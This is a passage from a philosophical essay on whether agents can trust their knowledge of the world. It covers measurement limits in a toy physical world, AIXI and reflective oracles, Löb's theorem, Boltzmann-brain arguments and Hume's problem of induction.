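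Fankhauser and colleagues proved that such an observer can learn a set of variables together only if they are compatible, meaning that a quantity called their Poisson bracket is zero. The positions of two different particles are compatible, but the position and momentum of the same particle are not. The observer can learn either every position, every momentum, or certain combinations of the two, but at most half of the object's independent variables. The result resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although nothing in this world is quantum. It also reproduces a restriction that the physicist Robert Spekkens had assumed in a toy theory that imitates part of quantum mechanics.

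The model exaggerates the problem by letting the unknown momentum take any value, whereas a real instrument's momentum usually lies within known limits. If the disturbance is small compared with the object's momentum, a real observer can know both variables approximately, which is often enough.

### Learning about the past and the future

One might suspect that these observers face a limit only because they have incomplete access to their own states. The 2024 paper suggested that an observer with full access could break the limit. To find out, Gonda and colleagues varied two things separately. The observer's record could include half of its own variables or all of them. Its initial information could fix none, half or all of the variables of the apparatus that enters the interaction. This is how much each kind of observer can learn about an object:

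| Record of own state | Initial information | Past state | Future state | Both, repeatably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | None | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Half | Complete | All | All | All |
| Complete | None | All | Nothing | Nothing |
| Complete | Half | All | All | Half |
| Complete | Complete | All | All | All |

"Half" means at most half of the object's variables, and only compatible ones. "Past" and "future" refer to the object's state before and after the interaction. An observer that records only half of its own variables can still learn everything about the object if it is large enough and knows the apparatus's initial state completely. For example, half of a four-variable observer is two variables, enough to record both variables of a two-variable object.

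Prediction is more limited than retrodiction, which is learning about the past. Without initial information, an observer with complete access to its own state can learn everything about an object's past but nothing about its future. It learns about the past by swapping states with the object, so that its own state is now exactly what the object's state used to be. The object's future remains unknown because the object now has the observer's old state, which nobody knew.

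Prediction needs initial information, as a small example shows. Suppose the object and the pointer are each in state 0 or 1, and nothing is known about either, so four combinations are possible. A reversible interaction only rearranges these combinations, so all four remain possible afterwards, and reading the pointer doesn't narrow down the object's state. Now suppose the pointer is known to start at 0. Only two combinations are possible, and an interaction can flip the pointer whenever the object is in state 1, so that afterwards the two states always match. Gonda and colleagues note that the need for initial information applies to any theory with reversible laws.

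The most interesting row is the one with a complete record and half of the initial information. This observer can learn either the object's whole past state or its whole future state, depending on which interaction it chooses. The interaction that reveals the future state disturbs the object and leaves a matching trace in the observer's record. This is somewhat like a clerk replacing the letter in an envelope with a random page and keeping a carbon copy. The clerk knows what is in the envelope now but has learned nothing about the original letter. Gonda and colleagues add that such an observer can't choose in advance exactly which state it will leave the object in.

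Neither method gives a repeatable measurement, which is one that would produce the same result if immediately repeated. With repeatable measurements, this observer can learn at most half of the object's variables, even with full access to its own state. Complete initial information removes this limit, but no interaction in this world can increase the information an observer starts with.

### What a pointer reading means

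An observer also cannot learn anything from a record alone. If a pointer reads 4, the object's position is 4 only if the pointer started at 0 and moved by exactly the object's position. If the pointer started at 3, the position is 1. If it started at 0 but moved by twice the object's position, the position is 2. Gonda and colleagues therefore assume that the observer already knows how the interaction works and which initial states are possible. They count this as background knowledge, which need not be part of the record.

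Wolpert illustrates the same point with a video of a falling tree. If the video is encrypted and a scientist cannot decrypt it, the scientist does not observe the fall by watching the video, even though the recording depends on what happened to the tree. Wolpert also considers a rock on the Moon. Its temperature depends on whether it is in sunlight, but we would not say that the rock knows whether it is in sunlight, because it can't answer questions about that.

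If an agent learned how an interaction works from an earlier measurement, then reading the record of that measurement also required background knowledge. This chain has to begin somewhere, and for a frog it can begin with evolution, because a frog whose brain misread the signals from its eyes would catch few flies. The frog's interpretation has to fit the world well enough, but the frog doesn't need to know why it works.

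### A learner that leaves itself out

An agent that could observe its surroundings perfectly would still have to predict a world that contains its own choices. This is a problem for AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000 as a standard for artificial general intelligence. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept (an observation and a reward). It considers every program that could turn its actions into percepts and gives shorter programs more weight, as in the universal distribution. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

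AIXI is in the same position as Alexei at his video game. It expects the world to respond to its actions, but not to change how it chooses them. Its hypotheses are programs and AIXI itself is uncomputable, so no hypothesis fully describes a world that contains AIXI. Realizability therefore fails when AIXI has to predict itself or another agent like it.

We cannot simply add the missing agent to the list of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why with two learners trying to predict each other. If we add the second learner's behaviour to the first learner's hypotheses, the first learner's predictions change, and its behaviour may change too. The second learner's hypotheses may not include this new behaviour. If we add it, the second learner's behaviour may also change, and the first learner's hypotheses may no longer include it.

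Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a more direct repair called "joint AIXI". It treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and applies the universal distribution to all of it, so it predicts its own actions in the same way as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter considered a world in which each percept, a 0 or a 1, copies the action just taken. A person would probably see the rule within a few rounds, but they proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident of it. The total probability it gives to the correct percepts falls towards zero, so its prediction loss grows without limit. Ordinary AIXI's loss in the same world stays below a fixed bound.

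The difference is that in joint AIXI, a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it is worse at predicting the world. For illustration, suppose that hypothesis A treats the actions as coin tosses and says that the world always copies them. It gives each round a probability of 0.5. Hypothesis B predicts every action correctly, but gives only a 60% chance that the copied percept will follow and a 40% chance that the sequence will end. It gives each round a probability of 0.6. After 100 rounds, B has gained on A by a factor of

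$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^{100} \approx 80 \text{ million}$$

although A is right about the world. If a program can generate the actions, some other hypothesis will predict both the actions and the copying correctly, and it will eventually win. No program can generate the sequences that defeat joint AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy. The universal distribution's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than one, because programs may stop producing output. For example, it might give 0.6 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, leaving 0.3 for the possibility that no bit follows. Normalisation rescales the first two probabilities to about 0.86 and 0.14, so that they add up to one. With this change, joint AIXI's predictions converge on the truth in any deterministic world that a program can describe, whatever actions are taken. Together, the two results imply that in the copying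 world, the original agent does learn that a 1 is far more likely than a 0 after it plays a 1, and its lasting doubt is about whether another percept will come at all. Wyeth and Hutter think the remedy probably does not extend to worlds with chance events, but the question is open.

Their negative result assumes that an adversary could have chosen the actions, but a working joint AIXI would choose its own. It might never produce an action sequence that defeats it, so nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable worlds.

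### Oracles that can toss a coin

To satisfy realizability, a set of hypotheses must include worlds containing agents that use those same hypotheses. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano made this possible in 2015 with "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that answer questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than *p*?". The machine may itself consult the oracle. For a machine that always produces an output, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random.

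The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a machine that queries the oracle about whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rule allows a random answer in that case.

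This machine is much like Wolpert's lamp. The oracle can't guarantee a correct yes-or-no prediction of the machine's next output, so it is still subject to his theorem. But it makes a consistent probability possible, which is enough for realizability. An AIXI-like agent with a reflective oracle can include itself among its hypotheses, and its predictions converge on the true probabilities.

Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer can approximate a reflective oracle with answers that converge in the limit. The agent is part of its world in the sense that the same program generates both, but it still needs unlimited computing power, so it is not small.

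The 2025 work on embedded universal predictive intelligence adds another oracle, the "reflective universal inductor". Each hypothesis here is a universe, a program that generates the agent's actions and percepts together. The agent predicts by averaging over these universes, and the oracle answers questions about the predictions, such as whether the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is greater than *p*. The universes may contain agents that consult the same oracle, so the oracle's answers and the predictions depend on each other. The researchers proved that such a consistent oracle exists, and that its predictions converge on the truth in every universe in the set.

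The new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, has the advantage of leaving out the probability that a machine never finishes, which a reflective oracle can arbitrarily reassign to either output. Its disadvantages are that all agents using it must share the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

Being part of the world can also help an agent learn. A program for a universe with two copies of an agent needs the agent's code only once, so the universal distribution assigns that universe a higher probability than an otherwise similar one with two unrelated agents. The researchers proved that under this prior, an agent's behaviour is never independent of the rest of its world. The agent's own choices are therefore evidence about what similar agents will do.

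The paper applies this to a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice will cooperate. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Their objection is about how an agent should act, and an agent trying to predict what its copy will do in the same situation would still be foolish to ignore what it knows about itself.

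### Why a reasoner cannot prove itself sound

An agent may also want to know whether it can trust its own reasoning. If it accepts only what it can prove in a formal system such as arithmetic, it cannot prove that everything the system proves is true. This limit follows from a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, and it holds for any consistent system that can express enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.

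Write □*P* for "the system proves *P*". Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then it proves } P$$

In other words, the system can prove "if I can prove *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can prove *P* itself. The proof uses a sentence *L* that means, roughly, "If this sentence is provable, then *P*". Kurt Gödel's methods guarantee that there is such a sentence. Assume that the system proves □*P* → *P*. It can then reason as follows:

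1. Suppose that *L* is provable. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that *L* is provable. From these two facts and the meaning of *L*, it can prove *P*. Therefore □*L* → □*P*.
2. By assumption, □*P* → *P*. Therefore □*L* → *P*.
3. But this is just what *L* means, so the system has now proved *L*, and can prove □*L* as well.
4. From *L* and □*L*, it follows that *P*.

A system that could prove its own soundness could prove, in particular, that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. Löb's theorem applied to 0 = 1 is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

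A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, but it can't do the same for itself. So when an agent is deciding whether to rely on its future self, or on a copy that reasons in the same system, it can check any particular proof but can't prove in advance that every conclusion its successor reaches will be true.

These limits give an agent no reason to doubt arithmetic or stop using it. A system's proof of its own soundness would be weak evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove the same thing about itself. An agent can also settle for less than proof. For example, logical induction can assign a high probability to the claim that a consistent theory has no proof of a contradiction up to some chosen length.

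### Complete knowledge and useful knowledge

These limits rule out complete knowledge, but they do little to undermine the weaker premise that an agent can learn some useful part of its world. A frog can catch a fly by predicting where it will be, without also predicting its own prediction. An observer that can learn only half of an object's variables may need only that half. An engineer can rely on arithmetic without a proof that it is sound.

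The limits are more serious when the useful part of the world includes rivals that can predict as well as the agent can. Even then, the agent can often do well by using probabilities, as a goalkeeper does.

The toy world of particles adds the requirement that an observer start with some information about its apparatus. Without it, the observer cannot learn anything about the object's state after a measurement, however regular the laws are. Something has to start in a condition that the observer can rely on, and nothing in the toy world can create such a condition from complete ignorance. Gonda and colleagues suggest that in the real world, the low entropy of the early universe may have provided this condition, and that living things may now get it from sources such as sunlight. They treat this as a working hypothesis, which observers can support by induction but cannot prove.

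## Does the argument depend on records that it cannot vouch for?

Hartle's argument appeals to evolution, and he tested it against a history of the universe that began long before anyone could observe it. Biologists learned about evolution from fossils and genes, cosmologists learned about the early universe from old light, and most other people know about either only from memories of reading about it. But all of this evidence exists in the present. Anyone who treats a bone as the trace of an animal already assumes that the past was regular enough to leave traces and preserve them. Since the argument concludes that the past was regular, it seems circular. An agent's belief that it has functioned for a long time has the same weakness, because it comes from memory.

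A footprint is evidence that someone walked past only if the sand was smooth beforehand. Similarly, the pointer in Gonda and colleagues' toy world shows an object's position only if the pointer started at zero. Physicists connect this requirement with the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements look the same on a large scale. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, argue that all known processes that could produce reliable memories depend on the second law. But the evidence for the second law comes from records of past experiments.

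### A brain without a history

A Boltzmann brain is a conscious brain that forms by chance out of matter in thermal equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy, with memories of a life it never had. The idea grew out of the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's suggestion in the 1890s that the universe as a whole might be in equilibrium and that we might live in a region that fluctuated out of it by chance. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, recounts how Arthur Eddington found the flaw in this suggestion in 1931. Small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones, so a fluctuation that contains observers should contain little else.

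Carroll estimates that brains would form at a rate of about one in $e^{10^{66}}$, a number so large that the choice of units makes no difference. A universe only as old as ours is now would almost certainly contain none. But the leading cosmological model arguably allows the universe to last forever. In $e^{10^{122}}$ seconds there would be roughly $e^{10^{122}}$ such brains, compared with at most about 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers. A great many of the brains would have exactly your current memories.

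Such a brain could think through Hartle's argument and agree with it just before falling apart, although it never had any ancestors. It is a counterexample to the claim that every reasoner needs a regular history. It doesn't refute Hartle's own premise about information-gathering subsystems, because it has acquired no information about its surroundings and has no time to act on a prediction. It still needs the laws of physics to hold while it thinks. But its memories are not reliably correlated with earlier events, and it cannot discover this by examining them.

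### How symmetric laws lead to a false past

The mere possibility of being such a brain is no more worrying than the possibility that life is a dream. Some physicists take it more seriously because of an argument that it is probable:

1. The known laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time.
2. The entropy of the world is now well below its maximum.
3. Consider every history that obeys the laws and fits our present data, and treat them all as equally probable.
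4. In nearly all of these histories, entropy rises after the present.
5. Because the laws are symmetric, entropy was also higher before the present in nearly all of them.
6. The present is therefore most probably the low point of a chance fluctuation, and our records formed by accident.

In a simple model, a hundred balls lie in two boxes, and every second a random ball jumps to the other box. After a long time, each box usually holds about 50. Suppose that we look then and find 80 balls on the left. The next ball to jump has an 80% chance of being one of those 80, so there will probably be 79 on the left a second from now. The model behaves the same way in both directions of time, so there is also an 80% chance that there were 79 a second ago. We are therefore probably seeing the peak of a fluctuation.

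If the boxes have been left to chance, a state with 80 balls on the left will almost never have come from one with all 100 there, because only one arrangement has all 100 on the left, whereas about 5 × 10²⁰ have exactly 80. In the same way, a past with even lower entropy than the present is less probable than the present, so assuming one seems to leave even more to explain.

The argument depends heavily on treating all the histories as equally probable. Einstein's expectation of chaos came from a similar prior.

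### Where did the laws come from?

Rovelli and Wolpert write $L$ for the known laws, $D$ for all our present data, including memories and records, and $B$ for the hypothesis that we are Boltzmann brains. An arrow means "makes very probable". The argument above becomes

$$(D, L) \rightarrow B$$

They accept this inference but ask how anyone came to know $L$. Laws relate events at different times, so data about a single moment cannot reveal them. A photograph of a ball in mid-air, for example, is compatible with any law of motion. Physicists also need data about the past, and they get it by assuming that their records are reliable. Call this assumption $R$. Then

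$$(D, R) \rightarrow L \qquad \text{and} \qquad (D, R, L) \rightarrow \text{not } B$$

because a Boltzmann brain's records are not reliable. Without $R$ we have no reason to believe $L$, and $D$ alone does not support $B$. Anyone who argues for $B$ has used $R$ to reach the laws and then discarded it.

Rovelli and Wolpert compare this to a murder case. One video places Bob in John's house when John died, and Bob's fingerprints are on the gun. A second video shows a robber taking the gun from Bob's coat and shooting John. The first video makes Bob look guilty only if somebody hides the second.

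One could object that $L$ might be true regardless of how we learned it. Rovelli and Wolpert answer that a probability expresses what someone should believe given what they take to be reliable, and that we take the laws to be reliable only because we trust the records. This is a good answer to anyone who wants us to believe $B$. But a critic may ask what entitles us to $R$ without wanting us to believe anything.

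### Theories that undermine their own evidence

Carroll thinks no observation could settle whether we are random fluctuations. He imagines a scientist who checks a radio telescope again and finds the microwave background still there, although a random fluctuation would probably have vanished. A colleague replies that in a universe full of fluctuations, most observers who remember making this check are fluctuations too.

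Carroll objects that the theory describing such a universe is "cognitively unstable". If the theory is true, we are probably fluctuations, and what we think we know about physics is probably accidental. We would then have no good reason to believe the theory. He recommends giving such theories a prior probability of zero or very close to it.

Carroll, Rovelli and Wolpert agree that nobody can use physics they have learned to conclude that they are a Boltzmann brain. Rovelli and Wolpert reject only that inference, but Carroll also rejects any cosmological theory in which most observers with our data would be fluctuations. As a claim about what is true, this rejection goes too far. Whether the universe lasts long enough to produce many Boltzmann brains depends on such things as the stability of empty space, not on whether the answer is convenient for us. Carroll himself defends rejecting such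 theories partly on pragmatic grounds.

In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2025) doubts that there is any instability. He imagines that you swallow a pill, then read on the bottle that it contains "Labelscramble", a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on labels. Trusting the label seems to give you a reason not to trust it. But suppose you were already certain that you could see those words only if you had taken the drug. You should then conclude that you have taken it and that your hallucination happens to be correct, so what you see can be evidence that your eyesight is failing.

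In another version, the drug makes people see 100 random characters, which would almost always be gibberish. A readable label is then strong evidence that you have not taken the drug, even if the label names it. What you should believe depends on how probable your experience is under each hypothesis, which the appearance of instability does not determine.

### Choosing a moment to start from

Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, treat the entropy of the universe as a random process, like the number of balls in the left-hand box. If $x_t$ is the entropy at time $t$, then for any values $a$ and $b$ and any interval $k$,

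$$P(x_{t+k}=a \mid x_t=b) = P(x_{t-k}=a \mid x_t=b)$$

The process is therefore symmetric in time. It also follows the same rule at every moment, so no moment is special. To get a history from it, we must specify the entropy at one or more times, and the process does not determine which times to use.

If we know only that 80 of the 100 balls are on the left now, there were probably 79 there a second ago. If we also know that all 100 were on the left 26 seconds ago, there is a 79% chance that there were 81 a second ago, so the balls were probably spreading out, as the second law would lead us to expect. The rule for how the balls move is the same in both cases.

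The Boltzmann-brain hypothesis conditions only on the entropy of the present, and so implies that entropy was higher in the past. The past hypothesis, the usual explanation of the second law, conditions only on the very low entropy of the universe around the Big Bang, and so implies that entropy has been rising ever since. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that the two hypotheses have the same form and that each depends on an arbitrary choice of which single moment to condition on.

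They also describe a hypothesis between these two, in which entropy reached the low point of a fluctuation in the year 1000 and has risen since. Records of the last thousand years are therefore reliable, including those of every experiment in modern physics. Anything that seems older, such as a Roman coin, was part of the fluctuation. This hypothesis does not undermine the evidence for the laws of physics, so the charge of instability does not apply to it.

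Wolpert and colleagues argue that we should condition on every moment for which we have reliable data, including the present and the Big Bang. Doing so can rule out the Boltzmann-brain hypothesis. It may also require a small change to the second law. That is because if today's entropy is lower than we would expect so long after the Big Bang, it has probably been falling very recently. They also suggest that before astronomers had evidence of the Big Bang, scientists should have considered the Boltzmann-brain hypothesis as probable as the second law.

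However, the evidence for the Big Bang is another set of records. An agent that conditions on it has already assumed that telescopes, notebooks and memories can be trusted. The 2025 paper accepts this and notes that the only known way to establish the second law is ultimately to assume it.

### What a coherent circle can establish

Rovelli and Wolpert admitted in 2024 that their reasoning is circular. We trust the second law because of our records, which we trust because of the second law. They consider this harmless as long as the whole picture stays "coherent, effective and predictive".

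A short calculation in the 2025 paper shows how little coherence establishes by itself. Let $a$ be "our records are reliable" and $b$ be "the second law holds". By the rules of probability,

$$\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(b \mid a)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

If claims $a$ and $b$ each make the other nearly certain, they are about equally probable, but that probability could be high or low. Suppose there is a 1% chance that both are true, a 98.99% chance that neither is, a 0.005% chance that only $a$ is true, and a 0.005% chance that only $b$ is. Each claim then makes the other 99.5% likely, although both are almost certainly false.

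The hypothesis about the year 1000 is also coherent, and it predicts future experiments just as well as ordinary history does. Past predictive success cannot justify trusting memory from scratch either, because we know about the successes by remembering them. Coherence doesn't show that an agent's beliefs are true, but it is still worth having, since an agent whose beliefs contradict one another has to give up at least one of them.

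The usual argument that we are Boltzmann brains therefore undermines itself, but this does not show that our records are reliable. Wolpert and colleagues say that the standard argument fails to establish that hypothesis and that the standard criticisms fail to refute it. An agent that accepts $R$ can use Hartle's argument, but that argument can't give the agent a reason to accept $R$.

### Could evidence destroy our trust in records?

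Most people start out trusting their memories. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, ask whether evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains should change that. They assume that we have already answered ordinary scepticism, so that the prior probability of being such a brain is very low. Let $O$ be the hypothesis that you are an ordinary observer. Then

$$\frac{P(B \mid D)}{P(O \mid D)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(D \mid B)}{P(D \mid O)}$$

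An ordinary observer's experiences have to make some sense, but a random brain could experience any jumble. Coherent experience is therefore less likely for the brain, so the last fraction is below one. If the prior odds of being such a brain were one to a million and coherent experience were a thousand times less likely for a brain, the odds would fall to one to a billion. Dogramaci and Schoenfield conclude that you could accept that the universe contains vast numbers of brains with exactly your experiences and still be confident that you are not one of them.

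This conflicts with a principle called Center Indifference, under which you should give equal probability to being any of the observers in a world who share your evidence. If 999 of 1,000 such observers were Boltzmann brains, the principle implies that you should be 99.9% sure you were one. Dogramaci and Schoenfield reject it because they think it is absurd that, even if you supposed you were an ordinary observer, no evidence could make it more likely than not that the vast majority of observers with your evidence were Boltzmann brains.

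In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, the philosopher John Pittard defends Center Indifference and traces the absurd result to another premise. Dogramaci and Schoenfield had assumed that, whatever your evidence is, if you are a Boltzmann brain, it remains improbable that the vast majority of brains with that evidence are too. But suppose you remember tossing 100 fair coins and getting 100 tails. An ordinary observer has about one chance in 10³⁰ of seeing this. A random brain with a memory of how many tails came up might have one chance in 101 of remembering 100, because its memory has nothing to do with real coins. Even if only a tenth of the brains with orderly experiences were Boltzmann brains, those with this memory would outnumber ordinary observers with it by about 10²⁷ to one. Pittard's correction is convincing, but it only removes an objection to Center Indifference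 and doesn't prove the principle.

Pittard also thinks that most of the debate has focused on the wrong danger. If the evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains came to seem as strong as the evidence for other galaxies, then under Center Indifference you could not both accept the theory and keep trusting your memory. You might decide that the scientists were wrong, but with evidence that strong, it could be more likely that you were dreaming or that someone was deceiving you about what scientists had found. You would then stop trusting your records without ever thinking that you were a Boltzmann brain. Pittard concedes that the present evidence is much too weak for this.

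Both sides begin by trusting memory to some degree, so neither shows that memory is trustworthy. They disagree about whether evidence from cosmology could ever undermine that trust.

### What makes a record about anything?

Stoica (2025), in *What makes you an observer?*, argues that an observer could know nothing about the world if physical structure were all there is. In quantum theory, a vector represents the state of the universe, and operators represent properties such as position. Take a transformation $S$ that leaves the Hamiltonian $H$ unchanged, and use it to replace each position operator $x$ with

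$$x' = S\,x\,S^{\dagger}$$

After we transform the momentum operators in the same way, the new operators have exactly the same relations to one another and to $H$ as the old ones. If only relations matter, the new operators can represent positions just as well. Stoica argues that some of these transformations leave the observer's particles unchanged but change the world outside. The same brain, believing that there is a red apple in the kitchen, then belongs to one description in which the apple is red and another in which it is green. Stoica concludes that the descriptions in which the brain is wrong far outnumber those in which it is right.

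The second law doesn't help, because the alternative descriptions apply to a universe that already obeys it. Natural selection doesn't help either, because there are always further descriptions in which a brain with the same structure is wrong about its surroundings. Stoica infers that matter must have an intrinsic nature beyond its relations, and that because of this nature, only some of these structures are conscious observers.

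The argument does expose a gap in the definition of an information-gathering subsystem, because describing a subsystem's internal states does not determine what those states are about. Hartle's account also needs a choice of variables, such as the quasiclassical ones, in which the subsystem's states match its surroundings.

The stronger claim, that the observer knows nothing, is less convincing. Stoica writes only that there "seems" to be plenty of freedom to change the outside world without changing the observer. The forces between a brain and its surroundings depend on the distances between their particles, which should restrict that freedom. And if a brain's state matches the apple in one set of variables, that correlation still exists even if it is absent from another set. Stoica would answer that nothing in the structure favours the first set.

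The argument for an intrinsic nature also assumes that we know things about the world, such as the colour of the apple. Stoica therefore takes for granted that observers can trust what they perceive and remember, and draws a conclusion about matter from this. An agent that doubted its records could not use the argument to restore its confidence in them.

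## Can the expectation be justified without assuming it?

An agent that trusts its records can learn a lot about past regularities, but to plan anything it must expect some of them to continue. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what argument could support this expectation, and concluded that none could. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sets out Hume's reasoning as a dilemma.

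In Hume's example of induction, we expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because bread has nourished people so far. Inferences of this kind seem to assume that cases we have not observed resemble those we have. Hume thought that pure reasoning cannot prove this assumption, because it establishes only what it would be contradictory to deny, and there is no contradiction in nature changing its course. Experience cannot justify the assumption either, because past uniformity is a reason to expect future uniformity only if the future resembles the past, which is the point at issue. The no-free-lunch theorem reaches a similar result by counting possible worlds, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) traces the theorem's history back to Hume.

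Hume did not want people to stop making such inferences. He thought they come from habit and are as unavoidable as loving someone who is good to us. He also noticed how well our habits fit the course of nature, and called the fit a kind of "pre-established harmony". Natural selection offers an explanation Hume did not have, which is that animals whose expectations fitted badly left fewer descendants. Explaining the fit this way does not necessarily justify our expectations.

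### Using induction to defend induction

The evolutionary defence of induction is that our ancestors survived by expecting past patterns to continue, so the habit is reliable and will continue to serve us well.

An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, and rule-circular if it uses a rule whose reliability is the conclusion. The evolutionary defence is rule-circular because its premises concern only the past, and the step from "this habit has worked" to "this habit will work" is an induction. (The premises also depend on fossils and memories, which raise the separate problem of trusting records.) Hartle's argument avoids this circle as long as its conclusion concerns only the regularity that a subsystem needs while it functions. Extending that conclusion to tomorrow requires induction.

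James van Cleve argued in 1984 that rule-circularity is acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, his defence relies on externalism, the view that a belief can be justified by facts the believer has not checked. A child can learn by looking that there is a dog in the garden, without first establishing that eyes are reliable. Similarly, if induction is reliable, people who apply it to its own record can justifiably conclude that it is, even though they did not know this beforehand.

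Another defence is that nothing more basic could justify a fundamental rule. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts *p*, and accepts that *p* implies *q*, but refuses to conclude *q*. Achilles persuades it to accept a further premise, that if both of these are true then *q* is true, but it still refuses. No number of extra premises will help, because the tortoise will not use the rule of inference. So no deductive argument for deduction would convince someone who rejects deduction. Löb's theorem sets a related limit on what a formal system can prove about itself.

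Bad rules can pass the same test, however. A counter-inductivist expects whatever has usually happened to stop happening. Counter-induction has usually failed, so by its own rule it should now succeed. Van Cleve can reply that counter-induction is unreliable and so justifies nothing, but we wanted to find out which rule is reliable. His defence therefore shows only that if induction is reliable, we can be justified in believing that it is.

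A rule-circular argument also can't convince anyone who doubts the rule, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* adds that such an argument can't restore justification once there is a reason to think the rule unreliable. The philosopher David Papineau answered that the argument is "not supposed to do very much". It checks the beliefs of people who already use induction. This is a modest but real benefit, because if induction's record had been poor, inductive reasoning from that record would have supported giving it up.

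Ordinary induction shares its good record with other rules. One is "expect past patterns to continue until 2050, and then expect the opposite", which resembles Hutter's models that depart from the known laws at some later date. Natural selection could not have favoured ordinary induction over this rule, since animals following either would have behaved identically up to now. Nelson Goodman made the same point in 1955 with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first observed afterwards. The evolutionary defence therefore needs a further reason to prefer the rule without a date.

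John Norton and Samir Okasha deny that there is a general rule of induction to defend. Someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far shouldn't expect to be under 40 on all future ones, so the inferences we accept must depend on particular facts about their subjects. For example, a prediction about bread depends on facts about wheat and digestion. These facts need support from other inductions, which depend on further facts, so Hume's circle is replaced by a regress. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly, but it is hard to see how it could end without an unsupported expectation about the future.

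### Order as a condition of experience

Hume had tried to derive the idea of causation from experience. Immanuel Kant replied in 1781 that experience is possible only through concepts the mind brings to it, including causation. Someone looking over a house can start at the roof or the door, but someone watching a boat drift downstream has to see it upstream first. Kant held that we can experience the boat's movement as an event in the world, and not just as a series of our own sensations, only by taking the order of what we see to be fixed by a rule. If he was right, we can know in advance that every event we experience has a cause.

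Causes alone would not make the world comprehensible. In the encrypted world described earlier, every digit follows from a rule, but no inhabitant has time to find it. Kant recognised a similar problem in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), where he allowed that the particular laws of nature might be so numerous and varied that we could find no order in them. He concluded that investigators must presuppose that nature is suited to our understanding, for example that its variety falls under a few principles. He regarded this presupposition as a rule we set for our own inquiries, not for nature.

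In the 1936 essay where he called the world's comprehensibility a mystery, Einstein also credited Kant with realising that the idea of a real external world would be senseless without it. Hartle's argument, too, starts from what must be true for anyone to exist who could ask the question. But Kant traced the order to the mind's concepts, whereas Hartle finds it in the world. A frog, for example, needs flies to move smoothly whether or not it has any concepts. Kant's claim about causation covers everything anyone could experience, including the future, while Hartle relies on facts about how physical subsystems work and gets only as much regularity as those subsystems need.

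The standard objection to arguments like Kant's is that a presupposition can be necessary without being true. A climber caught in a storm can plan a descent only by assuming that there is a way down, but there may not be one. The philosopher Barry Stroud argued in 1968 that a sceptic can usually grant that we must believe something for our thinking to make sense, and still ask whether it is true. Kant could answer that the world we experience is partly the product of our own concepts, so it must have the order they require. But this answer gives up any claim about the world as it is apart from our experience. Kant also can't use it to show that nature is suited to our understanding, because he treated that assumption only as a guide to inquiry.

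Hartle's conclusion about the past avoids this objection because it starts from the fact that a subsystem has functioned, not from something the subsystem has to assume. But someone who argues that the world will stay regular because agents could not plan otherwise would repeat the climber's mistake on a larger scale.

### If any method works

Hans Reichenbach, writing in 1938, accepted that Hume's argument was unanswerable and looked for a reason to use induction that did not require evidence that it would succeed. Philosophers call this a vindication, to distinguish it from a justification. Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, summarises the idea in a table:

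| | Nature is uniform | Nature is haphazard |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction | Many true and useful beliefs | Few true and useful beliefs |
| Use another method | Few true and useful beliefs | Few true and useful beliefs |

If the table is right, induction is sometimes better than the alternatives and never worse. Reichenbach compared it to operating on a gravely ill patient when the operation might fail but the doctor knows it is the only treatment that could work.

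Reichenbach's exact claim was about frequencies. If an event has happened in *m* of *n* cases, his rule is to act as if its long-run frequency were *m*/*n*, and to revise that estimate as more cases come in. If the observed frequency has no limit, no method can find one. If it does have a limit, the rule must succeed, because the observed frequency will by definition eventually come within any chosen distance of that limit and stay there.

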